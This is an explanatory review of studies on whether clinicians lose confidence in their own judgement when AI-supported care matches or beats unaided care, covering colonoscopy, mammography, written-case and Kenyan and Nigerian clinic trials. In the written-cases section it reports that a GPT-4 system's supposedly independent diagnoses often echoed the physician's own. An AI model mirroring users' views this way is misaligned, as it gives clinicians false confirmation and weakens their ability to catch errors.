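# Clinicians' confidence in their own judgement when AI-supported care matches or outperforms unaided care

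## What does it mean for a clinician to lose confidence in their own judgement?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now read scans, classify heart sounds and suggest diagnoses, and in some tasks doctors who use them do as well as, or better than, doctors who work without them. Some researchers worry that clinicians who see how good the AI is may come to doubt their own judgement and stop challenging the AI, even when it is wrong. Finding out whether this happens requires evidence and a clear definition of "confidence", because the word covers several things that do not always change together.

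A radiologist checking chest scans for lung cancer sees a small shadow in the left lung and judges it to be an old scar. The AI marks the same shadow as suspicious. Suppose her hospital has checked 1,000 earlier scans against biopsies and follow-up, and found that she correctly classified 880 as suspicious or not, while the AI correctly classified 920 (the figures are invented). What should she now think of her own reading, and what will she think of it after a year of similar disagreements?

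The radiologist's 880 comes from *unaided care*, in which the clinician decides without AI output. In *AI-supported care*, she would look at the AI's mark and then decide. The AI's 920 is its score acting alone, which is neither kind of care. Nobody can work out from these two figures how often she would be right with the AI's output in front of her.

### The terms, applied to one scan

*Diagnostic confidence* is how sure a clinician is of one particular decision, such as that a shadow on a scan is a scar. *Diagnostic self-efficacy* is her belief that she can generally diagnose correctly. One puzzling shadow can make her less sure of that diagnosis without changing her belief in her overall ability.

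*Calibration* is how closely stated confidence matches the actual rate of being right. A clinician who says she is 90 per cent sure of her reading on each of a hundred scans is perfectly calibrated at that level if she is right on ninety of them, and overconfident if she is right on seventy. Both overconfidence and underconfidence can harm patients. *Improving medical residents' self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy*, a study of doctors in training, links overconfidence to premature closure, in which a physician stops considering alternatives too early, and links underconfidence in a correct diagnosis to needless tests and delay.

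*Disconfirmation* occurs when the AI's answer contradicts a clinician's. She can then respond with *deference*, adopting the AI's answer, or *override*, keeping her own. Both terms describe her action, whatever she believes. She may defer while privately sure that she is looking at a scar, because the worklist is long and a missed cancer would be hard to explain when the record shows that the AI flagged it. She may also override despite serious doubts, out of habit or pride.

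*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept automated advice without enough checking, so its errors go uncaught. In the older literature on cockpits and control rooms, Mosier and colleagues defined it formally as the use of automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", a definition repeated in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes two kinds of error that result among clinicians. In an error of commission, the clinician follows wrong advice despite holding information that contradicts it. For example, a radiologist reports a nodule the AI marked as suspicious, although last year's scan shows the same scar. In an error of omission, the clinician fails to act because no prompt came, as when the AI leaves a real tumour unmarked and the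 radiologist does not look there. An omission involves no disagreement with the AI. The radiologist never formed an answer that she could have defended, so her confidence in her answer plays no part in the error.

*Deskilling* is the loss of the ability to do a task unaided after relying on a tool for it. In *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine*, Natali, Marconi and colleagues (2025) reviewed the literature on deskilling and distinguished it from what they call upskilling inhibition, where trainees never acquire a skill because the AI keeps supplying the answer. They treat reduced professional confidence as a risk in addition to the loss of skill.

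Skill and confidence should be kept separate because a clinician can lose either one without the other. Suppose the radiologist has worked with the AI for five years and now finds fewer tumours without it than she used to. Her AI-assisted reports have been excellent throughout, and she takes the credit for them, so she has lost skill but kept her confidence. During an outage, this makes her more dangerous than a colleague who knows he is out of practice. Now suppose instead that she reads as well as she did five years ago, but vividly remembers the three cancers that the AI caught and she missed. She has kept her skill but lost confidence. Someone who looked only at her AI-supported results could not tell these two cases apart.

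### The worry as a chain

*Understanding the AI Wave* (Biro and Salvador, 2025), a brief funded by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), describes clinicians moving from making decisions to reviewing the AI's output as the "final filter". Biro and Salvador warn that with prolonged reliance on AI, a radiologist "may gradually lose confidence or proficiency" in reading scans without it. Losing confidence would make her a worse reviewer, because a reviewer is useful only if she is willing to contradict the AI.

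As evidence, though, the passage carries no weight. It is a hypothetical example with a "may" in it, the AHRQ brief offers no data for it, and a notice at the front leaves responsibility for the contents with the two authors and not with the agency. It also runs confidence and proficiency together under the one heading of deskilling. Other statements of the worry have the same standing. UCLA Health's *Researchers pose five guiding questions to improve the use of artificial intelligence*, a 2025 press release about a framework for designing diagnostic AI, includes loss of confidence in one's own diagnostic judgement in a list of possible drawbacks. In *Artificial Intelligence in Prehospital Tele-Emergency Medicine*, a 2026 survey, one respondent feared that a physician might come to "no longer trust enough their own abilities and experience". Informed people find the idea plausible, then.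 To find out whether it is true, it helps to break it into the steps that it assumes:

1. AI-supported care equals or beats unaided care.
2. Clinicians see this and rate themselves lower.
3. Because they rate themselves lower, they override the AI less.
4. AI errors that they would otherwise have caught reach patients.

Each step needs its own kind of evidence. To test the claim about quality of care, researchers have to give comparable clinicians the same sort of cases with and without AI and score both groups against a reference standard such as biopsy. The accuracy of the AI alone is not a substitute for this comparison. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026), 48 physicians and final-year medical students classified recorded heart sounds with an AI's recommendation available. In the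 opening block of trials, the AI was right 90 per cent of the time, and the participants who had its advice were right about 81 per cent of the time. Using the AI's accuracy to measure the quality of AI-supported care would therefore have overstated it by about nine percentage points.

The claim about self-rating assumes that clinicians learn how the AI performs against them, which in many departments they never do systematically, and that they then apply the lesson to themselves. A radiologist can accept that the AI beats the average reader and still consider herself well above average. To test the claim, researchers would need clinicians' self-ratings from before the AI arrived and from some time after, along with self-ratings from similar clinicians who worked without it. Self-ratings might also fall for reasons other than a fair comparison of results, such as *confidence alignment*, in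 which a person's self-confidence moves towards the confidence that an AI displays, whether or not that confidence is justified.

To show that clinicians override the AI less often, researchers need to record the clinician's answer before seeing the AI's, the AI's answer, and the final decision for every case. They can then count how often clinicians kept their own answer when the AI disagreed. They need further evidence to show that lost confidence is the cause, because overrides also fall when the clinic gets busier, managers start to audit disagreements, or the vendor releases a better model, even if clinicians are as confident in their own judgement as before.

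The relevant cases for judging harm are those in which the AI was wrong, the clinician alone would have been right, and the final decision followed the AI. Someone then has to trace what happened to the patient, since a later test or a colleague may still catch the mistake. The harm also has to be weighed against the benefit, because a clinician who overrides the AI less often also rejects its good advice less often. Biro and Salvador make this point about trust in general, arguing that clinicians who over-trust AI save the most time but are less likely to catch its mistakes, while those who under-trust it may spend so much effort checking that they gain nothing.

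Clinicians can also accept an AI's errors without losing confidence in their own judgement. A confident radiologist can still approve a wrong answer because she is tired. A study in which clinicians accept bad advice is therefore evidence about automation bias or deference, and is evidence about self-doubt only if the researchers measured that too.

### When losing confidence is the right response

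Suppose the radiologist and the AI disagreed on 100 of the 1,000 scans. Each scan poses a yes-or-no question, so exactly one of them was right in each disagreement. The AI was right on 40 more scans overall, so it must have been right in 70 of the disagreements and the radiologist in 30. They agreed on the other 900 scans, and were both right on 850 and both wrong on 50.

When the AI contradicts the radiologist and she has nothing else to go on, she should be only about 30 per cent sure of her first answer, however sure she was before. That steep fall in diagnostic confidence is warranted, but her self-efficacy should not fall with it. She still reads 88 scans in 100 correctly by herself, even though the AI reads 92 correctly. It would be a mistake to apply the 30 per cent to her judgement in general and, on a night without the AI, order three extra tests for a shadow that she can read perfectly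 well.

A drop in self-efficacy is warranted if it brings a clinician's confidence closer to her actual accuracy. Suppose she is right 88 times in 100 without AI but believes she is right 95 times. If a year with the AI lowers her estimate to 88, she is better calibrated, and nobody should try to restore her old confidence. If her estimate falls to 75, the loss is unwarranted. A clinician's unaided accuracy may itself fall, in which case a lower self-rating would be accurate and her skill would need repair. This may have happened to Polish endoscopists. *Artificial intelligence in advanced endoscopic imaging* reports that their detection rate without AI went from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent after continuous exposure to it. A study therefore cannot show that a fall in confidence is a problem without also measuring the clinicians' unaided accuracy.

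Some would go further and welcome the deference. *Ethics of artificial intelligence in embryo assessment* says clinicians' reliance on AI "might be understandable" where it outperforms people, then turns to the dangers. Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors, among them AI investors, argue much more strongly in a 2026 viewpoint reported by Medical Economics that having humans correct the AI's errors is likely to make its performance worse. The invented hospital gives their view some support, since a radiologist who always defers scores 920 and one who never does scores 880.

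But she was still right on 30 scans that the AI got wrong, and if she could pick them out, the pair would read 950 correctly. To judge when to overrule an AI that is usually right, she has to use information it lacks. Unwarranted loss of confidence matters in practice because she is unlikely to use that information if she has concluded that her own readings are worthless. Confidence that matches her accuracy on average is not enough. A radiologist who is right on 88 per cent of scans and feels 88 per cent sure of every one is perfectly calibrated, but she cannot tell which disagreements with the AI are worth pursuing.

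### How researchers measure it

The most common way to measure clinicians' confidence is to have them rate it for each case. Schlicker and colleagues asked "How confident are you in your classification?" and offered five answers, from "I am guessing" to "Absolutely confident". Such ratings measure diagnostic confidence, but researchers must convert them before assessing calibration, since "fairly confident" does not correspond to any particular percentage. Researchers measure self-efficacy with questionnaires that use general statements about one's ability, which are better suited than case ratings to tracking slow change over months. They also need override rates, which record behaviour. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, cautions that clinicians' reliance on AI may change while their reported confidence stays the same.

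When confidence is measured matters more than which scale is used. Most studies ask for the rating while the AI's answer is on the screen, so they measure confidence in the joint judgement of clinician and AI. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents read mammograms and then reassessed them with AI. They changed their classification in 9.7 per cent of readings and their confidence in 19.2 per cent, mostly upwards. They did no second reading without AI for comparison, so the rise may have come from looking twice. The stated source of the advice also seems to matter. Radiologists in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* rated their confidence 0.32 points higher on a seven-point scale when the advice was labelled as coming from AI rather than a human, though the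 label could not have changed their skill at reading X-rays. These results don't show how confident the same doctors would feel without AI, and their unaided confidence could fall even as their AI-supported confidence rises.

A better procedure is to have participants rate their confidence before they see the AI's answer. In *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, a 2026 trial, participants diagnosed each of ten written cases and rated their confidence before the AI's conclusion appeared. They could revise their diagnosis if it differed from the AI's, and they then rated their confidence again. Schlicker and colleagues did much the same with 24 people, half of their participants. Over 40 recordings, these participants' confidence before they saw the AI's answer fell, while their unaided accuracy did not. A single rating at the end would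 not have shown this.

That looks like a small-scale case of unwarranted erosion, and Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the participants questioned themselves when they should have questioned the AI. However, the experiment was very different from the chain described above. The researchers deliberately made the AI get steadily worse, from 90 per cent right to none, after telling participants that it had scored 96 per cent in validation. Everyone went through the blocks in the same order and no group worked without AI, so tiredness could account for some of the fall. Someone who gives a rating before seeing the AI's answer also knows that the answer is coming, which may make her more careless about her first opinion or more nervous of being shown up. To learn how a year of working with a more accurate AI affects a radiologist's confidence in her own judgement, researchers would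 have to ask her about it on days when the AI is off, both before it is introduced and long after, and check her readings on the same days.

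## Where does AI-supported care now match or outperform unaided care?

Whether clinicians perform at least as well with AI as without it depends on the task and on what the researchers compared. The worry about lost confidence is based on comparisons between clinicians with and without AI. Newspapers more often report comparisons between AI alone and clinicians alone, but AI can do better in these without improving anyone's care. Some researchers also compare AI alone with clinicians who use it, to find out whether the clinician adds anything. This last comparison tests the claim by Ezekiel Emanuel and his co-authors that human correction is likely to make AI perform worse.

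### Colonoscopy

In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Computer-aided detection software analyses the live video and draws a box around anything that looks like an adenoma. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma.

The largest comparison of endoscopists with and without computer-aided detection devices comes from the US Veterans Health Administration. *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026) used records of more than 334,000 colonoscopies to compare 42 randomly chosen facilities that received the devices with 97 that did not. The adenoma detection rate rose from 50.7 to 54.9 per cent at the facilities with devices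 and fell from 51.8 to 51.1 per cent at the others, a net gain of about five percentage points.

Endoscopists gained a similar amount from the AI colonoscopy tool whatever their starting level, and even those who already found adenomas in more than 65 per cent of examinations improved. A good endoscopist therefore can't assume that the tool helps only less able colleagues. Dominitz said in GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* that he had expected the weaker endoscopists to gain most.

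The researchers did not know whether the device was on during any particular examination, so they measured the effect of having it available. They also had no data on polyp size, and the two groups found cancers at similar rates. Whether detecting the extra adenomas reduces deaths is still unknown. *AI-assisted colonoscopy linked to higher adenoma detection* (GI & Hepatology News, 2026) describes an analysis of US health records in which the rate of cancers appearing between colonoscopies was nearly half that of earlier practice. This was a before-and-after comparison, so other improvements in colonoscopy may have contributed.

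A German trial seems to contradict the Veterans Affairs result. In *Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices*, Lux, Saßmannshausen and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 914 patients to colonoscopy with or without AI. The ten endoscopists, who all had more than ten years' experience, found adenomas in 34.5 per cent of patients with AI and 32.9 per cent without, a difference that could easily be chance. heise online's *Colonoscopy study* reported this as "little help to experienced doctors" and described a ceiling effect, in which good doctors have less room to improve.

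The ceiling explanation fits badly with the gains among the best endoscopists in the Veterans Affairs study, although detection rates depend heavily on the patients and so don't compare well between countries. A simpler explanation is that the German trial was too small. Lux and colleagues designed it to detect a gain of nine points. Their confidence interval ran from 4.5 points worse with AI to 7.7 points better, which includes the American gain. They estimate that confirming an effect as small as the one they found would take more than 6,000 patients per group.

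*Clinical Evaluation of PolyDeep, A Computer-Aided Detection System* has the same weakness. Expert endoscopists examined 240 patients twice, so that the second examination could find what the first had missed. They missed 21.3 per cent of adenomas with AI and 18.1 per cent without, again a difference that could easily be due to chance. On balance, AI probably helps endoscopists find somewhat more adenomas, but many of the extra ones may be small. In the German trial, 74 per cent of the adenomas in the AI group measured under six millimetres, compared with 61 per cent in the other group.

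### Mammography

In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of the MASAI trial, in which researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this double reading or to AI-supported screening. The AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*.

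The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screen and the next scheduled one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided beforehand to call AI-supported screening no worse if the upper limit of that interval was below 1.20, a 20 per cent increase, so it narrowly passed. The trial did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers, despite AusDoc's headline.

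The evidence that AI-supported breast screening outperforms unaided screening is stronger for sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening detects. Sensitivity was 80.5 per cent with AI and 73.8 per cent without, and the two groups were equally good at clearing women who had no cancer. The radiologists in the AI group also had 44 per cent less reading to do, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

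MASAI compared two ways of running a screening programme. Most women in the AI group had their mammograms read by one radiologist with AI, while women in the other group had theirs read by two radiologists without it. A radiologist could fairly conclude that one reader with AI can often replace two without it. She could not tell from the trial how well she reads by herself, or how much the AI's marks improve her reading. The trial also had no group in which AI read the mammograms alone.

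### Written cases

Most comparisons between doctors and language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, have used written cases. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 US physicians an hour to work through up to six cases drawn from real patients. For each case the physicians proposed diagnoses, listed evidence for and against them, chose a final diagnosis and suggested next steps. The researchers instructed GPT-4, an OpenAI model, to compare its reasoning with the physician's and point out where they disagreed. Twenty-seven physicians saw its analysis before answering. The other 43 answered first, using ordinary resources such as Google and medical reference sites, and could revise their answers after seeing the AI's analysis.

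An earlier trial used the same cases and scoring with an ordinary version of GPT-4. *Superhuman performance of a large language model* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) includes that trial's results, so all three comparisons can be set side by side.

| Who answered the cases | Earlier trial, ordinary GPT-4 (medians) | Everett and colleagues, customised GPT-4 (means) |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians without AI | 74% | 75% |
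| Physicians with AI | 76% | 85% (AI first), 82% (AI second) |
| AI alone | 92% | 87% |

In the earlier trial, physicians had access to an AI that far outscored them and gained almost nothing from it. In the newer one they nearly caught up with it, and the remaining gap between them and the AI alone was not statistically significant. (The abstract gives the AI's score as 90 per cent, apparently the median, and it comes from only 30 answers.)

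Everett and colleagues credit the customised system for the improvement. Familiarity with generative AI could also account for some of it, since only 8 per cent of their participants had never used it, compared with 32 per cent in the earlier trial. The 75 per cent baseline comes from the first answers of physicians who later saw the AI's analysis. Those physicians also got a second look at each case, which may have helped by itself.

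The order of use made little difference to the total score (85 versus 82 per cent), and the gap could be chance. But physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored about 9 per cent higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that would most directly affect a patient. Everett and colleagues suspect that physicians find advice more persuasive before they have formed a view.

They also found that the AI tended to copy the physician. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48 per cent of the time when the physician had answered first, and 3 per cent of the time when the AI had. A physician who answers first may therefore get her own opinion back and mistake it for confirmation. The AI would disagree with her less often than an independent one would, giving her less reason to doubt herself, whether or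 not she was right.

Among the physicians who gave their own answers before consulting the AI, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps fell in 12 cases after the consultation and rose in 52.

### The o1-preview study

Brodeur and colleagues' own experiments compared a newer OpenAI model, o1-preview, with physicians. The final version of their study appeared in Science in April 2026 and drew wide press coverage. By then the model was long out of date, as OpenAI had released it in September 2024 and had since replaced it with better ones.

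The most realistic experiment used the records of 76 patients from an emergency department in Boston. At triage, when staff know least about a patient, the AI gave the right diagnosis or one very close to it about 67 per cent of the time, against roughly 55 and 50 per cent for two physicians, according to Hoodline (2026). In the 2024 preprint, which had 79 patients, the AI's lead over the better physician shrank as information came in, from 11 points at triage to 4 at admission to hospital. The assessors did not know which answers came from the AI, and said they couldn't tell for most answers.

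Angelo (2026) reports in *A Harvard study just found AI can now out-diagnose physicians* that both physicians specialised in internal medicine. Neither was treating the patients. Brodeur and colleagues also concede that emergency doctors spend much of their effort on other decisions, such as who needs treatment first and who can go home.

The word "superhuman" in the preprint's title is too strong for some of its results. On the six cases that Everett and colleagues later used, o1-preview scored 97 per cent, but its lead of about 20 points over unaided physicians narrowly missed statistical significance. It was also not significantly better than physicians at listing the dangerous diagnoses a doctor must not miss. Its lead was much clearer on five cases about managing patients, where it scored 86 per cent and unaided physicians scored 34 per cent.

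No physician in the study worked with o1-preview, so the results don't show whether a doctor would have done better with its help. Newer models may well score higher, but doctors could still fail to benefit from using them, as they did with GPT-4 in the earlier trial.

### What written cases leave out

Before a case is written up, someone has talked to the patient, examined her and decided what to record. Much of the skill in diagnosis lies in that work. Adam Rodman, one of the o1-preview researchers, says in Narang, *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?*, that he can hear the hesitation in a patient's voice, while the AI depends largely on information that a physician has gathered for it. Real hospital records are messier than teaching cases, but they too contain only what someone noticed and recorded.

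*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested a language model at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Health workers with a three-year diploma saw each patient, drafted a care plan and revised it after reading the model's feedback. A physician then independently examined and treated the same patient, and afterwards judged both versions of the health worker's plan without knowing which was which. Academic doctors judged a sample of the plans from the notes alone.

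In the study by Abaluck and colleagues, the academic doctors preferred the plans that health workers wrote with AI, but the physicians who had met the patients saw little or no improvement. The effect on laboratory testing was mixed. With AI, the health workers ordered fewer malaria tests that would have come back negative, but more anaemia and urinary infection tests that would have. They followed about a third of the model's recommendations and were only slightly better than chance at picking the ones that brought their plans closer to the physician's. If the researchers had relied on the written notes, as most do, they would have reported a success.

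### Trials in live care

Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Kenya, has tested a language model on a much larger scale. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who train for three years and then complete an internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the officers' notes during the visit and shows a red alert when it detects a serious problem.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians with and without an AI decision-support tool across 39,849 patient visits. Physicians who reviewed the notes found 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors in the AI group. Patients in that group were not significantly more likely to say they felt better. Staff of Penda and OpenAI ran the study, which is a reason for some caution.

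*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a later randomised trial at the same chain, led from outside the chain. The trial assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and tracked their patients for 14 days. Treatment failed in 2.2 per cent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 per cent in the other. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher. Expert reviewers again rated the AI group's notes, diagnoses and treatment plans as better.

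The Kenyan trial, like the Nigerian study, found better paperwork and no clear gain for patients. That may be because few patients got worse in either group, which left little room for AI to help. The clinicians also left much of the advice unused rather than simply deferring to the AI. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged about 92 per cent safe and appropriate, yet clinicians followed only 20 per cent in full and 57 per cent in part.

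All these trials and experiments used technology from 2025 or earlier. Models released in 2026 may be much more accurate, but no trial of this kind has yet tested whether clinicians give better care with them.

### What a clinician could notice

Most of the gains above are too small for one clinician to notice, and her confidence can fall only in response to something she perceives. In the Veterans Affairs study, the average endoscopist with a device performed about 270 colonoscopies before it arrived and 130 after. With so few procedures, her detection rate would typically change by four or five percentage points through chance alone, about as much as the device changed it. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports that, in the study's survey of endoscopists, 40 per cent perceived no effect on their detection rate, 46 per cent a slight improvement and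 2.4 per cent a marked one.

The MASAI radiologists had even less evidence, because the difference in interval cancers was about one per 5,000 women and those cancers appeared up to two years after screening.

When the AI draws a box on the screen around a polyp that an endoscopist hadn't noticed, it looks like proof that she would have missed the polyp, though she might have spotted it a second later. False alarms make her own judgement look better by comparison, and half of the surveyed endoscopists complained of too many. She never learns about the adenomas that both she and the AI missed.

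In one case reported by Michigan Public (2026), the AI raised a problem with a child whom a Penda clinician named Njeri would otherwise have sent home. "That's something I would have missed on any other day," she said. A specialist confirmed the problem.

Clinicians seem to rate the benefits of language models more highly than the evidence supports. Everyone who answered Korom and colleagues' survey of clinicians using AI Consult said it improved the care they gave, and three-quarters called the improvement substantial. The health workers in Kano also overwhelmingly found the feedback helpful, although the physicians who saw their patients detected little benefit. News coverage may also lead clinicians who don't use AI to believe it is superior. Semafor, for example, reported the o1-preview result under the headline *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026).

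These findings do not show that the clinicians lost confidence in their own judgement. During Korom and colleagues' study, the share of visits in which clinicians in the AI group triggered an initial red alert fell from 45 to 35 per cent, apparently because they had learned what would trigger one. A clinician who sees fewer alerts each month has some reason to think her own work is improving.

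## How does working with a stronger AI change people's confidence in themselves?

Working with a more accurate AI could make a clinician feel less able, because the AI keeps finding things she missed, or more able, because her results improve and she takes the credit. Researchers have tested several ways in which either could happen, mostly on members of the public rather than clinicians. These experiments can show that a mechanism exists, but not how strongly it affects a doctor with twenty years' experience.

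### Trust in the machine and trust in oneself

The idea that self-confidence governs people's use of machines comes from research on industrial plants. John Lee and Neville Moray argued in 1994 that operators weigh their trust in an automatic system against their confidence in doing the job by hand. *Does the domain of technology impact user trust* (Pak, 2016) restates the rule that people often do without automation when their self-confidence exceeds their trust in it.

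Much of the groundwork comes from Lee's doctoral dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992). Operators ran a simulated pasteurisation plant, which they could control by hand or through three automatic controllers, and rated their trust in the controllers and their self-confidence as they worked. A statistical model based on these two ratings and each operator's general leaning for or against automation accounted for 61 to 87 per cent of the variation in how much they used the controllers. Operators also checked on the automation more often when they distrusted it. They were not clinicians, and a plant controller takes over a task, whereas most medical AI offers an opinion on it.

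Under Lee and Moray's rule, a person can come to depend on a machine because she trusts it more or because she trusts herself less. Suppose a radiologist rates her own reading 88 out of 100 and the AI's 80. She will usually go with her own. If she then learns that the AI deserves 92, she will start deferring to it, even though her confidence in herself hasn't changed.

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), participants' beliefs about an AI's accuracy were a better predictor than their self-confidence of whether they let it answer for them. The researchers recruited 240 US adults online, again not clinicians, and gave them three tasks with a simulated AI. They fixed the AI's accuracy at 30 per cent for spotting grammatical errors, 60 per cent for planning trips and 90 per cent for answering questions about pictures. Participants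 chose ten times in each task whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer, and saw the correct answer each time.

Participants revised those beliefs in the right direction, but only about half as far as the evidence warranted. They also carried them into the next task, where the AI's accuracy was quite different. Participants who rated the AI ten points higher at the end of one task rated it three or four points higher at the start of the next. A clinician who has watched an AI do well on chest scans might likewise expect too much of it on other tasks.

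The paper is inconsistent about whether self-confidence still matters after accounting for these beliefs. Its abstract says more confident people still relied on the AI less, but its introduction says self-confidence no longer predicted their choices.

### Blaming oneself for the AI's mistakes

Chong, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Human confidence in artificial intelligence and in themselves*, had reached nearly the opposite conclusion, finding that people's confidence in themselves, not in the AI, drove their decisions to accept or reject its suggestions. The two experiments may disagree because they offered people different choices. Participants in the delegation experiment had to decide whether to hand over a question before they saw the AI's answer, so they had little but its reputation to go on, whereas Chong and colleagues' participants could judge an actual suggestion.

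They were judging positions on a chess board, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Human designers' dynamic confidence and decision-making with an AI teammate*, a summary of the wider project. The experiment therefore involved no clinical decisions. When the AI played badly, participants became less confident in themselves, and Chong and colleagues found that they often took the blame for its errors. The result is a loop:

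1. The AI makes a bad suggestion and the person accepts it.
2. She learns that the decision was wrong.
3. She blames herself, at least in part, and her self-confidence falls.
4. Because she is less sure of herself, she is more likely to accept the next suggestion.
5. The AI is still performing badly, so she is soon wrong again.

The loop resembles the worry about clinicians, but it depends on the AI being poor. With a good AI, most of the suggestions people accept turn out well. According to *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025), Chong and colleagues also found that success raised self-confidence. A more confident person then accepts fewer suggestions. On this mechanism alone, working with a stronger AI should make people more confident in themselves.

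The danger is greater when a usually good AI starts to fail, perhaps because a hospital has bought a new scanner. Doctors who have learned to accept its advice would keep accepting it for a while, and could blame themselves for the resulting errors. Schlicker and colleagues recorded a fall in confidence as their heart-sound AI deteriorated, which fits the first half of the loop. The loop would also be slow in most clinics, because a doctor may not learn for months that a decision was wrong, if she learns at all.

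In an engineering task from the same project, participants designed trusses, the frameworks of bars that hold up roofs and bridges, with suggestions from an AI. Their self-confidence did not at first depend on how accurate the AI was, but it fell when the accuracy changed without notice, whether the AI had got better or worse, Carnegie Mellon University reports. The cause was therefore probably the unexplained change and not how good the AI was. The university's summary gives no figures, so the finding deserves little weight, but it suggests that a hospital should tell clinicians when it updates their AI.

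### Picking up the AI's confidence

In confidence alignment, a person's confidence moves toward the confidence an AI displays. This can happen without anyone knowing who was right. Li and colleagues tested for it with 270 US crowdworkers, who guessed from facts such as age, education and occupation whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The task needed no special training, and the participants were not clinicians.

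Li and colleagues had each participant answer 40 questions alone, 40 with an AI and then 40 more alone. Participants gave an answer and a confidence level from 51 to 100 per cent for every question. In the middle stage they did this before seeing the AI's answer, so the ratings measured confidence in their own judgement, not in the joint decision. The AI then displayed its answer and a confidence level, which averaged 80.4 per cent. The AI was right 80 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent for participants working alone.

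Li and colleagues measured the gap between each person's average confidence and the AI's. The gap shrank when people worked with the AI. After the AI was removed, the gap was still smaller than at the start. Half the participants were told throughout whether their own answers and the AI's were correct. In this group, the lasting change was too small to distinguish from chance.

| Shrinkage of the gap since the first stage | With the AI | Afterwards, alone |
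|---|---|---|
| All participants | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Without feedback | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| With feedback | 0.32 | 0.18 (could be chance) |

The figures are in standard deviations, a measure of how much people differ from one another. Researchers conventionally call an effect of 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. "Afterwards" means later in the same session, so the experiment did not test whether the effects last for weeks. It made no significant difference whether the AI advised the participants, shared the decision with them or made the decision while they watched.

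Most people became more confident as their confidence moved towards the AI's. In the middle stage, 245 of the 270 were still less confident than the AI on average. Most were already overconfident, and they became more so without becoming more accurate. In the first stage, more accurate people had a slight tendency to be more confident, but this was no longer detectable in the other two stages.

Participants became more confident in themselves after working with an AI that was much better than they were, which is nearly the opposite of the worry about clinicians. When the AI acted as an adviser, the participants with the worst calibration were also less likely to adopt its answers, whether those answers were right or wrong. Li and colleagues think inflated confidence led these participants to stick with their own answers.

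The few people who started out more confident than the AI tended to become less confident. Experienced clinicians may well be in that position. For example, a radiologist might be right on 88 per cent of scans but believe she is right on 95 per cent. If her AI typically displays 80 per cent confidence, moving towards that figure would at first make her estimate of herself more accurate, but she would become underconfident if her estimate fell below 88 per cent. An AI that displayed 99 per cent would make her more overconfident. The AI's confidence doesn't measure her accuracy in either case.

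However, no group did all three stages without an AI, so people's confidence might have drifted towards the middle of the scale with practice anyway. Li and colleagues point out that accuracy did not change between stages, which makes learning an unlikely explanation, but people may still have become more familiar with the scale. Every participant also worked with the same AI, so showing that its displayed confidence affects people's own would require varying it and seeing whether theirs changes too.

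### Taking credit for the AI's work

An AI can also affect people's confidence by improving what they produce. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch, 2025), US adults recruited online, not clinicians, planned events such as a staff retreat and a camping trip. They rated their confidence in themselves from 1 to 7 before and after writing each plan.

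In their first study, 200 people could ask for advice written by GPT-4. The less confident they were in themselves, and the more confident in the AI, the more often they asked, as Lee and Moray would have predicted. Those who declined the advice gained more confidence in themselves than those who took it. But people chose whether to take the advice, so the difference might be due to the kind of person who declines it.

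The second study avoided that problem by randomly assigning about half of its 300 participants to receive AI advice. Everyone planned the first and last of four events alone, and the assigned group received advice on the two in between. Colombatto and colleagues conclude that receiving advice raised people's confidence in themselves.

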